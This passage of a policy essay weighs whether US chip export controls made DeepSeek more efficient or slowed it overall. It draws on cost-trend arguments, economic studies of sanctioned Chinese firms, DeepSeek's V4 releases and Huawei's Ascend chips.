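A lab that could train only the smaller model would probably have rejected sparse attention, which nearly broke even in the larger one. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so they may help much less in V3, which is about 6,000 times the size of the larger test model. Sanderson and colleagues did not test the mixture of experts, and the upper figure of their estimate for it comes from comparing V3 with Llama, two models that also differ in other ways.

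A shortage of chips would matter less if good researchers could make up for it by choosing experiments more carefully. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from how laboratories responded to prices:

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

K is the compute a lab uses for research, L is its number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to staff, the lab uses σ percent more compute per employee. A σ above 1 means staff and compute can largely replace each other, and a σ near 0 means adding one helps little without adding the other.

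Using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, Whitfill and Wu first estimated σ, which measures how easily research labor can replace compute, at 2.58. When they assumed instead that progress depends on experiments close to the size of the newest models, which need more compute as models grow, the estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. DeepSeek's talented staff could replace much of the missing compute if the first estimate is right, but almost none of it if the second is.

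The data are not good enough to show which of the two is correct. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every laboratory used a third as much for research as for training, a ratio taken from one news report about OpenAI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls their findings inconclusive and proposes an experiment in which laboratories give their teams random amounts of staff and compute. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice the compute, or both. In October 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still treated a compute bottleneck in research as possible.

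### Cost cuts at laboratories with plenty of chips

AI labs with plenty of chips have been cutting costs too. According to Amodei, every leading AI company regularly finds ways to get more from its compute. Most of these multiply efficiency by about 1.2, some by about 2, and a rare few by about 10. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year, apparently including gains from better hardware. Outsiders seldom notice because a company that can buy more chips spends the savings on a better model, so its total spending doesn't fall.

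On this view, V3's low training cost was close to what people should have expected. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before Amodei wrote the essay, so if costs fell fourfold a year, an equally good model would be three to four times cheaper to train by January 2025. Amodei judged V3 weaker than Sonnet and thought the gap accounted for another factor of two, so a model about eight times cheaper would be normal. Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, so V3, at $5.6 million, was "on-trend at best".

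Amodei had an interest in the conclusion because he heads a competitor and advocates stricter chip controls, and two of the numbers in his argument are personal estimates. The result also depends on what "a few" means. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was 5.4 times cheaper and fell short of the trend. If it cost $50 million, V3 was nine times cheaper and slightly beat the trend. Barnett cites a slower trend, in which the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year, which would lower the expected saving from eightfold to about sixfold.

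The choice of comparison matters more than any of this. Llama 3.1 405B came out five months before V3. If costs fall fourfold a year, they would fall by a factor of only 1.8 in that time, but V3 used a tenth of Llama's computation. V3 was therefore far ahead of the trend compared with Llama, but roughly on it compared with Sonnet. If Amodei's account of Sonnet is accurate, the two comparisons probably differ because Llama was unusually expensive to train for its date.

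Amodei also denied that the export controls were the main cause of DeepSeek's innovations. According to reports he could not confirm, DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including H800s and weaker versions. He guessed that the major American companies had only two to three times as many. If so, the shortage was mild. Under the upside-down U, a mild shortage should bring some benefit, but it also makes a constrained laboratory hardest to tell from an ordinary one.

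Some of the evidence on both sides consists of prices, which are a poor guide to costs. Amodei notes that Sonnet came out 15 months after the original GPT-4 and sold for about a tenth of the price, while DeepSeek's admirers point out that R1's price was 90 percent below o1's. But a price includes a profit margin, which may be large for a company with no close competitor and zero or negative for one with a rich parent. Suppose OpenAI charged $100 for work that cost it $20, and DeepSeek charged $10 for the same work, exactly what it cost. DeepSeek's price would be 90 percent lower, but its cost would be only 50 percent lower. These prices are also for using a finished model, so they are even weaker evidence about the cost of training one.

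### The laboratories that nobody counts

Using DeepSeek as evidence that scarcity helps can mislead, because DeepSeek is a success. If a chip shortage made one laboratory in ten remarkably efficient and crippled the other nine, commentators would write about the one and few people would hear of the rest. Research on frugal innovation has the same weakness. Ploeg and colleagues cite a review which found that 94 percent of the literature was purely qualitative, most of it case studies. Researchers tend to choose cases that worked. DeepSeek is also the only laboratory under embargo in the data that Whitfill and Wu used.

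A fair test would follow every laboratory that came under the chip rules in October 2022, including those that gave up. The closest evidence in DeepSeek's own story is an estimate Liang gave in July 2024, 21 months after the rules began. He said Chinese models needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. If scarcity reliably made laboratories efficient, the Chinese models should have needed less. The estimate was rough, and scarcity may take longer than 21 months to have an effect, but he was talking about the best Chinese models, not the failures.

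## What does DeepSeek's record imply for export controls?

People who accept the scarcity explanation often conclude that the export controls backfired. Brookings argued this in January 2025, on the grounds that engineers with plentiful chips have less reason to use them carefully. It also predicted that China would eventually make its own leading chips, and would then have plentiful compute as well as the efficient methods it had developed during the shortage. Brookings advised the US government to rely on domestic investment and light regulation instead of obstructing its rivals.

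RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, reached the opposite conclusion a week later. A laboratory's supply of chips limits how many experiments it can run and how many users it can serve. Serving and research also overlap, because laboratories now use their models to produce training data. American companies, with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, could apply DeepSeek's published methods on a far larger scale.

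Lin and Heim added that the controls had barely had a chance to work. DeepSeek's parent bought its A100s before they began, and the Commerce Department took a year to ban the H800, although it had recognized the mistake within a month. An effective rule would have left DeepSeek with the H20, a later Nvidia chip for China that computes 6.7 times more slowly than the H100. If computing speed were the only limit, V3's 54 days of pre-training would have taken about a year, which would have delayed the model but not prevented it. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) describe how the Chinese company Tencent powered its Hunyuan-Large model with H20s, and argue that more efficient software has eroded the advantage the controls created.

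One of RAND's arguments is weak. RAND claims that if a lack of compute led to better innovation, startups with few chips would lead the field, not companies that have invested over $500 million in chips. But most of those startups also lack money and experienced staff, whereas DeepSeek lacked only chips.

John Bansemer and Kyle Miller of CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, take a view between the two. They think limits on compute "likely catalysed some of these innovations", such as memory management and the use of synthetic data. The University of Virginia similarly credits the constraints with encouraging work that richer companies had neglected. Someone who holds this view can still favour tighter controls, because a chip shortage may make a laboratory more efficient but still set it back overall.

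The controls could have made DeepSeek more efficient, slowed it on balance, and sped up China's own chip industry, all at once. Brookings's evidence is mostly about efficiency and RAND's is mostly about the overall pace, so both could be right.

### Chinese firms under earlier controls

Economists have measured how US controls affected innovation in Chinese firms, with conflicting results. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, give Brookings the most support. They studied a 2007 rule that restricted sales to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but the US government dropped 18 of them after a review. Liu and colleagues compared firms that had imported the controlled products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones:

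effect = (change at importers of controlled products) − (change at importers of dropped products)

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as China's general boom in patents. The affected firms' purchases of controlled products from the United States fell by 89.5 percent in value. Their research spending rose by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent. Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods responded more strongly, filing about 4.6 times as many patents related to those goods as before.

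Officials weighed each product's military use and whether China could buy it elsewhere, so the products were not split into the two groups at random. An increase in patents also doesn't show that the firms caught up with what they could no longer buy.

Most of the other studies concern the Entity List, a US list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) compared Chinese firms that joined the list between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms that had similar patent histories. Listing reduced a firm's patents by 9.9 percent, or 14.0 percent when adjusted for quality using citations. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Patents fell in fields that used the listed firms' technologies but rose modestly in fields that supplied them.

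Two other studies found increases in research. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* covers companies on China's mainland stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022 and reports more patents and research after companies were added to the Entity List. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* reports that research spending relative to firm size rose 16.58 percent in the following year.

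*Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) shows why a rise in research intensity can mislead. Using matched firms from 2015 to 2022, it found no significant change in research spending, while the listed firms' total assets fell. Because intensity is research spending divided by a measure of firm size, a firm that kept its research budget constant and shrank by about 14 percent would show the same 16.58 percent increase. The paper also found that firms under the strictest licensing received more government subsidies, so some of the innovation in such studies may come from state money rather than from ingenuity under pressure.

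The type of loss may explain part of the disagreement. The firms in the 2007 study lost products, which they or their suppliers could try to replace, while the worst-hit firms on the Entity List lost research partners. DeepSeek is more like the firms in the 2007 study, because it lost access to products but could still read and use American research. The match is inexact because DeepSeek also needs chips for its research.

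### The arithmetic of 7 percent

A simple model shows how much efficiency a laboratory would need to make up for a shortage of chips:

capability = compute × efficiency

In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A hypothetical laboratory with 7 percent of a rival's computing capacity would need to be about 14 times as efficient to match that rival.

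| | Laboratory with 100 units of compute | Laboratory with 7 units |
|---|---|---|
| Both use the same methods | 100 × 1 = 100 | 7 × 1 = 7 |
| The smaller one makes its methods 14.3 times as efficient | 100 × 1 = 100 | 7 × 14.3 = 100 |
| It publishes them and the larger one adopts them | 100 × 14.3 = 1,430 | 7 × 14.3 = 100 |

RAND points out that American companies can adopt the methods DeepSeek publishes, which restores the original gap. Training V3 took about a tenth of the operations that training Llama 3.1 did. Even if that whole difference came from greater efficiency, and Meta adopted none of the methods behind it, a laboratory with 7 percent of Meta's compute would have only 72 percent of Meta's effective compute.

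A rival may be slow to adopt a method or may already have something equivalent, or the method may suit only one kind of cluster. The multiplication also exaggerates how much worse the smaller laboratory's models would be. In Amodei's example, each tenfold increase in the training budget adds 20 percentage points to the share of coding tasks solved, so a 14-fold increase would add about 23 points.

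The gap can also be measured in time. RAND cites an estimate that better algorithms have halved the compute needed for a given performance every eight months. At that pace, efficiency improves 14-fold in about 31 months. If both laboratories used the same methods and neither bought more chips, the smaller one would take that long to reach the larger one's present level.

### V4 and V4.1-Flash

DeepSeek's own estimate of its lag is far shorter. It released V4 in April 2026, 16 months after V3, and its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4*, puts the model about 3 to 6 months behind the best American models on reasoning tests. ChinaTalk, in an article also titled *DeepSeek-V4*, suspects that the real gap is larger. Even twice DeepSeek's figure would be well below 31 months. Either DeepSeek's compute disadvantage was much smaller than 14-fold, or the company offset much of it with better methods or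 by learning from its rivals' models, but the lag alone can't show which.

V4 needs less computation and memory than its predecessor, V3.2, on long inputs. On a million-token input, the larger version, V4-Pro, uses 27 percent as many operations per token as V3.2 and 10 percent as much memory for earlier tokens. For the smaller version, V4-Flash, the figures are 10 percent and 7 percent. DeepSeek was therefore still finding large efficiency gains more than three years after the controls began, as Brookings would expect.

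The size of V4-Pro's training run suggests that chips were also holding DeepSeek back. The model uses 49 billion parameters per token and trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, its pre-training took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations. That is three times V3's total, but only a quarter of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 nearly two years earlier. DeepSeek may not have wanted a larger run, but its other difficulties make that unlikely.

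Some of those difficulties came from an attempt to stop depending on Nvidia. The Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, translated in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek-V4*, reported that a training run failed badly in mid-2025 while DeepSeek was adapting its software to Huawei's Ascend chips. It also reported that DeepSeek postponed work on generating images and other media because it lacked compute and cash. ChinaTalk thinks the move to Huawei probably caused the failure and delayed V4 by months. It adds that DeepSeek was under more pressure than other Chinese laboratories to prove that domestic chips worked. If so, the controls slowed DeepSeek partly through the national effort to escape them. DeepSeek still trained V4 on Nvidia chips.

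The shortage also affected customers. When DeepSeek released V4, it said that a lack of high-end compute limited how many requests V4-Pro could handle, and that it expected to cut the price substantially once Huawei's new Ascend 950 systems shipped in volume. So a model that was cheap to run was still in short supply, which supports RAND's view that chips limit deployment.

Later in 2026 DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, which reduces running costs further. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model needs 890 bytes of memory for each earlier token, about a quarter of what V4-Flash needs and nearly 80 times less than V3's 70 kilobytes. It saves this memory by sharing the same stored numbers across several layers and storing them in 4 bits. The model also uses only 8 billion parameters per token while reading a prompt, compared with 16 billion while writing the answer, which helps software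 agents because they read far more than they write.

V4.1-Flash uses less of the fast memory attached to AI chips, which the US government restricted separately in December 2024. Induced innovation predicts this kind of saving. But every company that runs agents pays for this memory and so has a reason to use less of it, which makes V4.1-Flash weak evidence that the controls caused the saving. DeepSeek's engineers report that the model matches leading closed models on several standard agent tests but still trails them on scientific tasks requiring expert knowledge and on work with images.

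Taken together, the 2026 releases make it likely that export controls slowed DeepSeek overall, even if they also encouraged some of its savings.

### Huawei's chips

DeepSeek has mostly used Huawei's chips to run finished models, which is much easier than training new ones. An operator can divide users among separate groups of chips, so a fault in one group affects only that group's users. In training, thousands of chips have to exchange corrections at every step for weeks, and a single fault can stop the whole run.

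In June 2026 a team that included Huawei reported that it had post-trained V4-Pro on a cluster of at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, updating all of the model's parameters, according to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026). The claim came from a social media post by the Shenzhen government. If true, it shows that Ascend chips can update a very large model, but post-training can be a tiny part of training, as it was for V3.

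DeepSeek reportedly plans to go much further with its next model, V5, by training it on Huawei chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes this to a Chinese newspaper report based on industry sources. Li (2026) writes in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* that the Ascend 950 would be the main training hardware. According to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, Liang told investors he expected the first training chips from Huawei as early as the last quarter of 2026. If DeepSeek trains a competitive V5 on Huawei chips, it will have done what it apparently failed to do in 2025.

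DeepSeek is also helping to make Huawei's chips more useful to others. On September 30, 2026, it released versions of its main programming tools for Huawei's Ascend chips. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe this as a trade in which Huawei has chips but no leading laboratory to prove them, while DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027. DeepSeek would have had much less reason to do this work if it had been free to buy Nvidia's best chips, so the controls probably sped up a competitor.

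Better software does not produce more chips, however. The US ban on finished chips brings Huawei customers, but the ban on chipmaking equipment makes it harder for Huawei to supply them. RAND noted that Huawei's Ascend 910B was only 1.2 times as fast as its predecessor, while leading chip companies were tripling performance with each generation. Shan and Patel report that in 2026 only a fraction of the processors and memory units for the Ascend 950 met the target specification, so Huawei sold weaker ones in cheaper combinations. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek-V4* cites a Huawei plan to ship 750,000 of one version, the 950PR, that year and equates that with one week of American production, adjusted for quality.

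MERICS, a German research institute on China, likewise finds that Chinese AI chips do not yet match Nvidia's. It describes self-reliance as a top priority for Beijing, especially given the controls. But China had a policy of indigenous innovation long before 2022, and not all of Huawei's progress is due to the controls. Some of it came from restricted components that Huawei obtained despite them. RAND cites reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made at least hundreds of thousands of these AI chip components for Huawei.

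### Leaks and the current rules

DeepSeek and its Chinese competitors faced only a partial shortage. Chinese companies bought chips before each rule took effect, and they stockpiled high-bandwidth memory in 2024, when almost five months passed between the first reports of a ban and the ban itself. Smugglers brought in more chips. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news item on the research firm's data, reports that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts reached China. ChinaTalk writes that other Chinese laboratories relied on smuggled chips and on Nvidia chips rented in foreign data centres.

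These leaks weaken both sides' use of DeepSeek as evidence. Brookings can't attribute every saving to a shortage that many companies partly evaded, and RAND can't treat the Chinese models' success as the most that laboratories could achieve under effective controls. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) makes the more modest claim that the controls raised the cost and uncertainty of developing AI in China.

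The US government has now restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips, under an interim rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres now need a licence to use advanced chips, wherever the chips are, to provide "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered in China or have a Chinese parent. Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies that meet certain conditions. A further change makes it harder for chip factories to accept orders from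 designers without US approval.

Data centres with affected customers have until February 17, 2027 to obtain a licence or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule. It expects that Chinese laboratories may train their models in China and run them abroad, which would make the chip supply inside China more important for training.

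Washington has loosened another part of the controls. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the bureau, pressed staff to speed up approval of sales of the H200, an improved version of the H100. If DeepSeek can buy H200s in quantity, it will have a legal alternative to Huawei's Ascend chips for training V5. If it still chose Ascend, Chinese policy would explain the choice better than a shortage caused by American controls.
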